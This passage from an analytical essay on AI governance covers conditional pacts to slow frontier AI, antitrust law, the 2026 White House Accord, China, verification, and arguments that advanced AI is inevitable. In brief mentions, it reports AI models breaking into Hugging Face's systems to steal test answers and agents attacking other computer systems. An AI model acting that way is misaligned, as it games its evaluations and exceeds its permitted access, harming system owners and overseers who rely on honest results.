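Keeping the promise is worth 25, so a developer gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for more than six months. Quick verification reduces both the gain from cheating and the harm to the developer that kept its word. A fixed end date makes cheating more attractive, because a developer that starts cheating in the last month has little time left to suffer the consequences. A pact that ends when safety work reaches an agreed standard is harder to exploit in this way.

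Two companies that each say "we'll slow down if you do" can both keep their word and still race indefinitely, because neither condition is ever met. They need a shared trigger, such as a date or a test result, for both to start slowing down at the same time. They also need common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is willing, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If two chief executives would both like to slow down but each believes the other is determined to race, neither will slow down. A public promise can correct this mistake, because each can see that the other has heard it.

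The parties also have to decide how to respond to defection. The simplest response is to go back to racing, and in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt this is a believable threat because the betrayed company would want to race anyway. But it is a drastic response to evidence that may be wrong. If inspectors raise a false alarm in 2% of months and any alarm ends the pact, two honest companies have a 62% chance of getting through two years. If the false alarm rate is 5%, their chance is 29%. Someone therefore has to investigate an alarm before either company resumes racing.

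With more than two companies, the promise must specify how many others have to join. If each of five companies will slow down only when all the others do, one refusal stops all five from slowing down. If each requires only three others, four can slow down without the fifth, but then each would prefer to be the one that doesn't.

An appeal to slow down doesn't provide this assurance. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

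### What companies proposed in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic came close to making a conditional commitment. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May, and warned that AI might eventually build its own successors. It said that if developers could verify each other's conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

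This expectation was weaker than a promise, and it depended on verification systems that nobody had built. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that the companies had yet to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would judge disputes. Anthropic promised to research verification systems and discuss them with policymakers and other companies. In February it had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, so its rivals had some reason to want a firmer commitment.

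*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government in July to support work on the missing tools. Its signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Signing did not commit any of them to slow down, and the statement does not specify a level of danger at which anyone should.

The statement mainly helped create common knowledge, because the companies could now see that research leaders at their main rivals shared the concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help create that common knowledge, and that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with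 the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials. The companies still couldn't tell how much revenue any rival would give up because of the concern.

In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits outside evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do whatever others did, and lets them assess its training processes as well as its finished models.
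2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. The other two steps were proposals and bound nobody, including Anthropic. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should continue training but take enough time to make their models safe and let evaluators confirm it.

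He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Favaro and Clark had noted in June that the verification systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build. If both estimates are right, a treaty with full verification would come too late for that danger, and only the first two steps could help in time.

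The September calls by Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, made it easier for each company to believe that the others would talk. The two men risked little by making them, though, because neither call set a date or a speed that outsiders could later hold them to.

In his November essay, Amodei reported that the evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, so at least this promise had been kept. He also proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. A law would serve much the same purpose as a conditional commitment, because each company would know that its domestic rivals faced the same limits.

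### The antitrust problem

Even if companies agreed on a trigger and trusted their inspectors, US law might forbid the deal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could count as limiting output, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

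A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might treat AI differently, because its worst risks fall on people who never bought the product, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

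The legal risk of a commitment to pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries a high risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

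Features such as firm commitments, duties to notify each other and penalties for cheating give companies confidence in a pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. This may be one reason companies have kept their public offers vague.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). To win under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the subscribers would need to show an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public haven't necessarily made one. An executive who explicitly offers to slow down if rivals do the same comes closer to making one, because the offer invites rivals to accept.

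Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about the steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, improving its own tests or pausing. But Amodei has a point about joint work, where the legal position is less clear. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint testing and information sharing that would clearly be beneficial. An agreed limit on the speed of development, which no company can set alone, carries the greatest legal risk.

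A waiver might not be enough if it were only a federal promise not to prosecute. Felstead's analysis suggests that companies would still face class actions, triple damages and state attorneys general, who aren't bound by federal enforcement policy. The September plaintiffs, for example, were private customers. Felstead would prefer a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a legal mandate aren't conspiring. In June he saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could at least clarify when courts should apply the rule of reason to a pause.

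### The White House Accord

Eleven days after the subscribers sued, President Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's name for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

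- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

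On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The deadline for the board committees is less firm, as companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

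None of these terms limits how fast a company may train or release models, so a company could meet every deadline while speeding up. An audit that found a serious fault might slow a release, but the companies set no deadline for finishing audits, so a model could reach customers first. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

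Reactions to the accord differed mostly over whether more should follow it. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) is friendlier to self-regulation and calls a voluntary framework from the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, but still sees unanswered questions.

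The accord could make a later slowdown easier to arrange, because companies that already work with outside auditors could ask them to check a speed limit as well. For now, the auditors' task is to check safety controls. The main proposals supply these parts of a conditional commitment:

| | Shared trigger | Common knowledge | Verification | Response to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June proposal | Still to be agreed | Anthropic's own willingness | Still to be built | Anthropic need not slow down |
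| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | Concern among staff of several companies | Requests tools | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Legal speed limits | Published rules | Embedded evaluators and audits | Legal enforcement |
| Alaga and Schuett's scheme | A failed safety test | Notice to other developers | Shared auditor, in one version | Contract terms, in stricter versions |
| White House Accord | None | Six public signatures | Auditors of safety controls | None |

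The third and fourth rows are the most complete, but neither was in force by early December. The accord is the only entry that several rival companies have formally signed, and its terms on speed are the least demanding.

### Bringing in China

If companies in democracies slow down and others don't, the delay can't exceed their lead, just as when one company pauses alone. Suppose the nearest Chinese developer is six months behind and continues at full speed while American companies slow to three quarters of their previous speed. The Chinese developer catches up after two years, by which time the slowdown has delayed the frontier by six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would require either a lead of that length or China's cooperation.

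In November, Amodei urged the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls may lengthen the American lead, but they could also make China less willing to join a pact that would keep it in second place. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium, a state that is far behind keeps racing unless it greatly fears catastrophe, and both states are more willing to pause when the loser still gets a share of the benefits. Offering to share AI's medical or economic gains might therefore do more to persuade China to join than appealing to safety alone.

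The United States would have to change its position as well. Trump has resisted new safety rules and, Mascellino reports, said that AI companies should police themselves. China has no American offer to slow down that it could accept. Some Americans are pressing for one. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI.

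One published Chinese response to Anthropic's June post was wary. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before it called for a pause. A university commentary is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. The US and Chinese governments have taken one small step together, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September. The hotline could help them agree that a dangerous event has happened and that it is therefore time to act, but it doesn't let either side see what the other is training.

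### Verifying a slowdown

Inspectors would have to find the computers and then learn what they are being used for. Katzke and Futerman argue that the data centres needed for superintelligence would be too large to hide easily, yet Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. They can both be right, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't reveal whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers can use the same chips for almost anything, whereas a missile silo has one purpose.

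Automated research makes the inspectors' work even harder. If an agreement banned only training runs above a certain size, for example, a company could use the chips it normally rents to customers to run thousands of AI agents that look for more efficient training methods. The company would comply with the letter of the agreement and come out of the pause with a large advantage. An evaluator who can read internal research plans and talk to staff is more likely to notice this than one who only counts chips.

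Even a developer can miss what its own agents are doing, and then it can't reliably certify that they have stopped. During the summer, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

Between rival states, access is the hardest part. Neither is likely to let the other's inspectors read its research plans, and both would worry about exposing military secrets. Favaro and Clark argue that rivals can solve such problems, citing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union verified the removal of a whole class of missiles. Missiles are large physical objects, however, and so easier for inspectors to find than an AI model, which can be copied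 onto a set of drives.

### Open-weight developers

Conditional commitments are harder to apply to open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download. The usual threat, that everyone will race again if one party cheats, may not worry a developer that earns little from its models and mainly wants people to use them. If the leaders slow down, its free models also become more attractive by comparison, so it may gain users and prestige by staying out.

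Developers that release their models openly are easier to monitor in one respect, because anyone can test a published model. But nobody can recall a published model, so an agreement has to apply before publication. The most practical place to apply it is probably the data centre, since training a frontier model takes a great many chips whether or not the developer releases it. A government could require large data centres in its territory to report big training runs, including those of developers that never signed the agreement. This would work only where governments took part, and it would miss many of the people who later modify an open model, because they would need too few chips to attract notice.

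### Objections to a joint slowdown

Some critics doubt that there is anything to slow down for. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported scepticism about the June warning, and Anthropic itself accepted that progress might level off. A well-chosen trigger partly answers this doubt, because if the agreed danger signs never appear, the companies only have to run the tests and never have to slow down. But tests can be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with biological weapons, and a trigger that goes off too easily would impose the slowdown that sceptics think unnecessary.

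Others ask why companies need Washington to stop them when they could stop on their own. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief recorded this complaint about the July statement, alongside charges of virtue signalling and naivety about China. The companies can reply that a lone pause might only change who leads. That explains why they don't stop, but not why none has published a precise offer, with a trigger and a speed, that would take effect only if its rivals matched it. A company making such an offer would give up almost nothing unless its rivals accepted. Antitrust law is a partial excuse, though a company could send the same terms to Congress as a draft law.

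A slowdown could also protect the companies that ask for it by letting them spend less on training, keep their customers and face fewer challengers. The effect on competition depends on the rules. A limit on the most capable models restrains the leaders first and lets smaller companies catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing eliminates the leader's entire lead. Paperwork requirements, however, burden smaller companies more. A $10 million audit is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. Exempting developers well below the frontier would answer much of this objection. Felstead would add conditions to stop a safety agreement from becoming cover for ordinary collusion, which might mean that companies could discuss training limits but never prices.

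A delay would also mean that some people die whom AI could have saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI will save a million lives a year once it reaches a certain level, a year's delay means a million more deaths. Counting only lives, the delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur worldwide each year, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks an extra year of safety work would remove a tenth of it should accept the delay in either case, but someone who thinks the extra year would achieve nothing should reject it, however large the risk.

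The concern about handing China the lead applies most strongly to a slowdown by American companies alone. Under a conditional agreement with China, the United States could speed up again if China broke it, so the risk is how far China could get before anyone noticed. That risk is smaller if the two countries agree to slow down than if they agree to pause. If both had agreed to halt, China could erase a six-month American lead in six months by secretly working at full speed. If both had agreed to work at half speed, this would take a year, because China would gain only half a month on the United States each month.

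Verification remains the weak point of these commitments. A response to Anthropic's June post, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the post's warning but argued that the company had understated the barriers to controlling self-improving AI. If AI research sped up fivefold during a pact, a cheater could make five months of progress at the old pace in one month, and inspections that were once fast enough might come too late.

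## The argument that advanced AI is inevitable

A pact to slow down AI is worth negotiating only if a slowdown is possible and would achieve something. Many people doubt both conditions because they expect advanced AI to arrive whatever anyone decides. Mechanize, a startup that works on automating jobs, gives one of the strongest statements of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. It compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" and argues that people who ban a technology "only delay the inevitable".

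An inevitability belief is the belief that advanced AI, or a certain outcome of it, will come about whatever people decide. It can refer to at least four claims:

1. Advanced AI will exist some day.
2. It will come soon.
3. It will take a particular form.
4. Nothing can change its effects.

### Why "some day" doesn't settle the rest

People predicted unstoppable technological progress before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams, writing in the 1900s, extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who think AI is certain to transform society from those who think it likely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with AI in the 2040s, calls this our "destiny". The philosopher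 Nick Bostrom is more cautious. His prediction depends on technological progress continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. He thinks both conditions probably hold, but that neither is certain.

A few critics reject even the claim that advanced AI will exist some day. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible. It disputes the common argument that a computer could do anything a brain does because brains are physical systems and computers can reproduce what physical systems do. Even if artificial general intelligence is impossible, much of the danger remains. OpenAI's agents attacked other people's computer systems in the summer of 2026 without needing to match human intelligence in every respect.

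If advanced AI is certain to exist some day, it could still come in five years or in two hundred. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance that someone builds it:

| Chance each year | Built within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |

The probability approaches certainty in both rows, but the average wait is 20 years in the first and 100 in the second. Restraint that moved the world from the first row to the second would matter greatly to people alive today, even though it would only delay advanced AI.

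There is good evidence that advanced AI will come soon if companies carry on as they are. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that in June 2025 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2033, and progress since then has been fast. But forecasters have to guess how hard companies will try to build it, and a forecast that assumes a race can't be used to estimate when advanced AI would arrive without one.

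The same paper predicts that advanced AI will be designed to pursue goals, because customers save effort when they can hand over a task and let the system work out how to do it. That commercial pressure is real, but it doesn't determine how much freedom developers give these systems or which decisions a person has to approve. In a reply to Mechanize, the Cosmos Institute wants developers to build an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a version that can compete with the harmful one while keeping people in charge.

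Even if advanced AI is inevitable, its effects may not be. Cars spread almost everywhere, and someone who called them inevitable in 1900 would have been right, yet drivers waited decades for seatbelts. The spread of cars did not make the deaths in those decades inevitable. Allan Dafoe, who heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that people could have invented the seatbelt before the car.

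### The argument step by step

The argument against restraint usually runs like this:

1. The incentives to build advanced AI are very strong.
2. Many companies and countries are able to build it, or soon will be.
3. Nobody can enforce a worldwide halt.
4. So someone will build it.
5. So restraint is pointless.

Few people dispute that the incentives to build advanced AI are strong. The United States and China are spending billions of dollars, and the companies that succeed could earn far more. But people don't always act on strong incentives. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace also points out that a machine likely to kill its maker has no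 economic value to that maker. The incentive to build AI therefore depends on how dangerous people believe it is.

The claim that many actors can build advanced AI holds for past models but much less for future ones. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told a Senate subcommittee that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the published algorithms and send software anywhere. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes his remark but also cites research finding that almost every AI startup depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power. Published algorithms are of little use for training a frontier model without a very large number of chips.

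The cost of computing limits who can develop advanced AI, but this obstacle shrinks over time. Dafoe notes that researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any PhD student could experiment, and someone was bound to find out what worked. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. A two-year halt might require governments to monitor a few dozen data centres, but over twenty years they would have to monitor far more people, who would need far less equipment.

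Nobody can enforce a worldwide halt today, but Jan Kulveit, another critic of Mechanize, objects that humanity's ability to coordinate can change, so its present weakness doesn't show what it will be able to do later. Grace adds that people often hold back without an enforcer. For example, hardly anyone eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it. If AI were so dangerous that building it was bad even for the builder, accurate information might be enough to deter developers. At lower levels of risk, a developer can still gain by racing, so someone has to enforce the rules.

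So if nothing changes, someone will very probably build advanced AI. Restraint could still reduce the danger by delaying its arrival, and Mechanize concedes that barriers can delay a technology. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if advanced AI arrives now, and that each year of safety work before its arrival removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A three-year delay would lower the chance to about 14.6%, a reduction of more than a quarter, even though advanced AI is certain to arrive in both cases.

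Grace thinks people who worry about AI often wrongly treat temporary delays as worthless. Kulveit and the Cosmos Institute say Mechanize calls AI's course fixed while defending the choice to speed it up. These positions are in tension, because if a company can make advanced AI arrive sooner, its arrival date isn't fixed, and others may be able to delay it.

Restraint would be pointless if it made no difference when or how advanced AI was built. That could be so if safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, or if a careful developer's restraint only led a reckless one to do the work instead. Both are possible, but these claims about safety research and rivals don't depend on advanced AI being inevitable. Someone who believes them should oppose a slowdown even if advanced AI is avoidable.

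### How competition narrows the choices

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which society can resist but technology still has more influence. Many scholars use the term only as a criticism. When they study how an invention came about, they find people quarrelling, making mistakes and choosing between designs. Early bicycle builders, for example, had several competing ideas of what a bicycle should look like.

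Scholars who study whole centuries are more likely to find patterns that no individual seems to control. Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on the subject, thinks that they and scholars who study shorter periods can both be right about the scale they study. In his view, a community can choose how to live for a while, but if another group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, military and economic competition eventually forces the community to follow or lose resources to that group.

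His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. For roughly 200 years, Japan lived largely without guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to force Japan to open to trade. A revolution followed within 15 years, and Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

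Believers in inevitability can point out that Japan's restraint on weapons eventually ended, but 200 years is a very long delay. It lasted partly because Japan is an island. An AI company has no such protection, since a rival's new model can reach its customers within a day. Japan's restraint failed because other countries had kept building better weapons, and if they had all held back, no steamships would have come to Japan.

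Dafoe's theory is therefore a better argument against holding back alone than against holding back together. Competition can force people through the door only while they are competing, and an agreement that covered all the serious competitors would remove much of the pressure. Dafoe himself stresses global coordination, which he argues would let countries use even imperfectly controlled AI only where it was safe. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, also uses the image of a door but emphasises that people decide whether to go through it. He and Dafoe could agree about what happened in Japan and still disagree about how strong the pressure is today. Dafoe thinks it has weakened because military competition has declined, though warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politicians.

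He also answers critics who say that talk of AGI's arrival leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. He replies that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what they can change, or they will waste their effort on changes that the system resists just as strongly.

### When the belief fulfils itself

A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Jedlička argues that the course of AI will likewise depend on how people interpret what is coming. In game-theoretic terms, whether believing in a race helps to cause one depends on which game the participants are playing.

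In the earlier stag hunt, with payoffs of 50, 40, −10 and −23, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 13/23, or about 57%. Suppose both developers put that chance at 70%, so both hold back and get 50. Now suppose they read a persuasive essay arguing that AI can't be stopped, and each lowers its estimate to 50%. The expected payoff is now 13.5 for holding back and 15 for racing, so both race and get −10. Each will probably take the other's racing as proof that the essay was right, although neither would have raced without it. A belief that others will hold back can also be self-fulfilling.

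Grace's example of an AI race is even more sensitive to what each side expects the other to do. In her game, a side that builds AI loses 1 point, and building it carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each side loses 10. If the world survives, a side that built AI alone takes 10 points from the other. This is also a stag hunt, but each side should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will, so a little fatalism would be enough to start the race.

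If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, believing that advanced AI is inevitable doesn't change their best choice, because racing is dominant anyway. The belief can still do harm indirectly, because governments that think a race is unstoppable are unlikely to create the penalties needed to hold developers back.

Chicken gives the opposite result. A developer should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is below about 23%, because two developers racing is much more dangerous than one. A developer convinced that its rival will race would therefore hold back. The rival would still build AI, but with less risk than if both had raced.

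Believing that advanced AI is inevitable undermines cooperation only if the belief is about what other people will do. A developer can be sure that machines will one day outthink people without becoming less confident that its rival will keep a two-year pact. Fisher and Severini suggest that AGI may become inevitable largely because powerful competitors believe that it is. That is plausible in a stag hunt, but the effect would be hard to detect, because developers in a prisoner's dilemma would also race and talk about inevitability.

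### Technologies that people have held back

Past cases are more direct evidence of whether people can resist a valuable technology. Grace lists about ten technologies that she thinks people have slowed considerably out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and human gene editing.

Editing human embryos is one of the more telling cases, because a country might expect healthier or more capable citizens to give it a competitive advantage. Grace notes that hardly any country pursues it, even though countries have not explicitly agreed not to. The norm against it survived even after a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies and went to prison.

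Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is closer to what supporters of pacing AI have in mind. Scientists in the field organised a moratorium, then resumed under guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Scientists still developed genetic engineering, so in one sense it was inevitable, but the moratorium changed how they did it.

Restraint can also be a mistake. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is strong evidence that people can hold back something valuable for decades, but it also suggests that they may do so for poor reasons.

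Mechanize itself mentions human cloning and the decline of nuclear power in the United States, but argues that people control technology much less than they think. A defender of that view can reply that AI is more profitable than anything on Grace's list and harder to monitor. The point about profit is a good one, because a country that edited embryos would wait twenty years for the children to grow up, while an AI company can earn money from a new model within weeks. AI also helps with almost every kind of work, including military work, so more people lose something when it slows down.

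It is less clear whether AI development would be easier to monitor than embryo editing. A large data centre is harder to hide than an embryo-editing laboratory, which fits into a few rooms, but inspectors would have more trouble working out what the data centre was doing.

We also can't use Grace's list to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because she looked for cases where it did. A fair estimate would need a list of all the technologies people tried to slow, including those they failed to slow. Her examples do refute the claim that people never hold back a technology with large benefits, but they are weaker evidence that rival companies and states could hold back one expected to bring such quick rewards.

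### What senators heard about inevitability

Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The largest group of witnesses came from technology companies. She found that they often presented AI development as unavoidable, and that senators adopted the idea. Senator Cory Booker used the same image as Dally, saying there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle".

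Sam Altman of OpenAI described his company's choice as one between releasing its technology gradually, so that society could adjust, and building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. He left out the option of not building such a system, though he never quite said that AI was inevitable.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach attributes this to a belief in technological inevitability, but Blumenthal gave a slightly different reason. He compared AI to a gold rush, with everyone hurrying for the gold and few law enforcers around. That describes a collective action problem, and senators are among the few people who can help establish the missing enforcement. If Blumenthal thought that competition ruled out a pause, he was treating something Congress might change as fixed.

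The hearings can't show that the witnesses gave anyone this idea. Senators may have already held it, and Leach had no hearings without industry witnesses for comparison. She argues more convincingly that the industry was inconsistent when it called AI unstoppable but also warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. A witness could reconcile the two claims by saying that American rules would stop American companies but not foreign ones, but that would support an international agreement at least as much as leaving the companies alone.

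Industry leaders have since changed their tone. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI were all calling for slower development, which makes little sense if nobody can affect its speed. OpenAI's Sam Altman may still have believed that advanced AI would inevitably arrive, and simply wanted it to arrive later. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which he described the history of technology as a path from melted sand to computer chips to AI, and argues that this made a series of human choices look like a natural process.

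### Inevitability in rival stories about AI

Companies are not alone in talking this way. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite earlier research which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all portrayed AI as inevitable. They then compared texts from three camps that agree on very little:

| Text | What will happen | What could change it |
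|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction | AI disempowers or kills humanity | A global "off switch" for superintelligence |
| Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants faster progress | Technology and free markets bring abundance | Regulation and pessimism, which would spoil it |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms | AI deepens existing inequality | Resistance and reform led by the communities affected |

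Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless people adopt that camp's remedy. They call MIRI's account fatalistic because it describes catastrophe as practically certain without drastic action, and they think such stories leave too little room for gradual, practical regulation. Because they study only one text for each camp, they can illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is. They also don't establish how these ideas reach the people who make policy.

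They use "determinism" for two very different beliefs. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation thinks the operation could save the patient. MIRI's warning is conditional in the same way. MIRI may be wrong about the danger, or about there being only one remedy, but it asks governments to act because it thinks they can still change the outcome. Mechanize claims that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever it chooses, which gives governments no such reason to act. A reader who remembers MIRI's prediction but forgets its condition could also come away believing that the outcome is fixed.

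## How belief in inevitability affects public participation

Believing that advanced AI is inevitable could cause people not to engage in governing it, even if they still want it regulated. Non-engagement means taking no part in decisions about AI, for example by voting, signing petitions, attending meetings or joining a campaign. If nothing could stop advanced AI, there would be little reason to do these things. But people who expect advanced AI don't necessarily give up on governing it, and some may take part even though they doubt that regulation will work.

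### Wanting regulation

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute commissioned the polling firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 US adults. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 75% expected someone to develop expert-level AI, which would do a wide range of work as well as skilled people. It also reports that 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best people at almost every mental task. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.

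Since 75% and 64% add up to 139%, at least 39% of respondents must have both expected expert-level AI and supported a pause. By the same arithmetic, at least 48% expected expert-level AI and supported heavy regulation.

Bryson Gillette also tested how much respondents knew about what AI can already do:

| Knowledge of AI | Expect expert-level AI | Expect superhuman AI | See possible extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI |
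|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 77% | 79% |
| Moderate | 74% | 66% | 65% |
| Low | 59% | 54% | 48% |

The high-knowledge group was the most likely to expect superhuman AI. It was also the most worried about it, and it supported stronger regulation. Knowledge may not be the reason, because this group was also older and better educated than the low-knowledge group. Still, its members did not seem resigned to superhuman AI.

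The institute campaigns for a pause, so its survey deserves some caution. Respondents also rated each approach to AI separately and could support several. Among those who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both. Pew Research Center, which does not campaign for a pause, found similar unease. In February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

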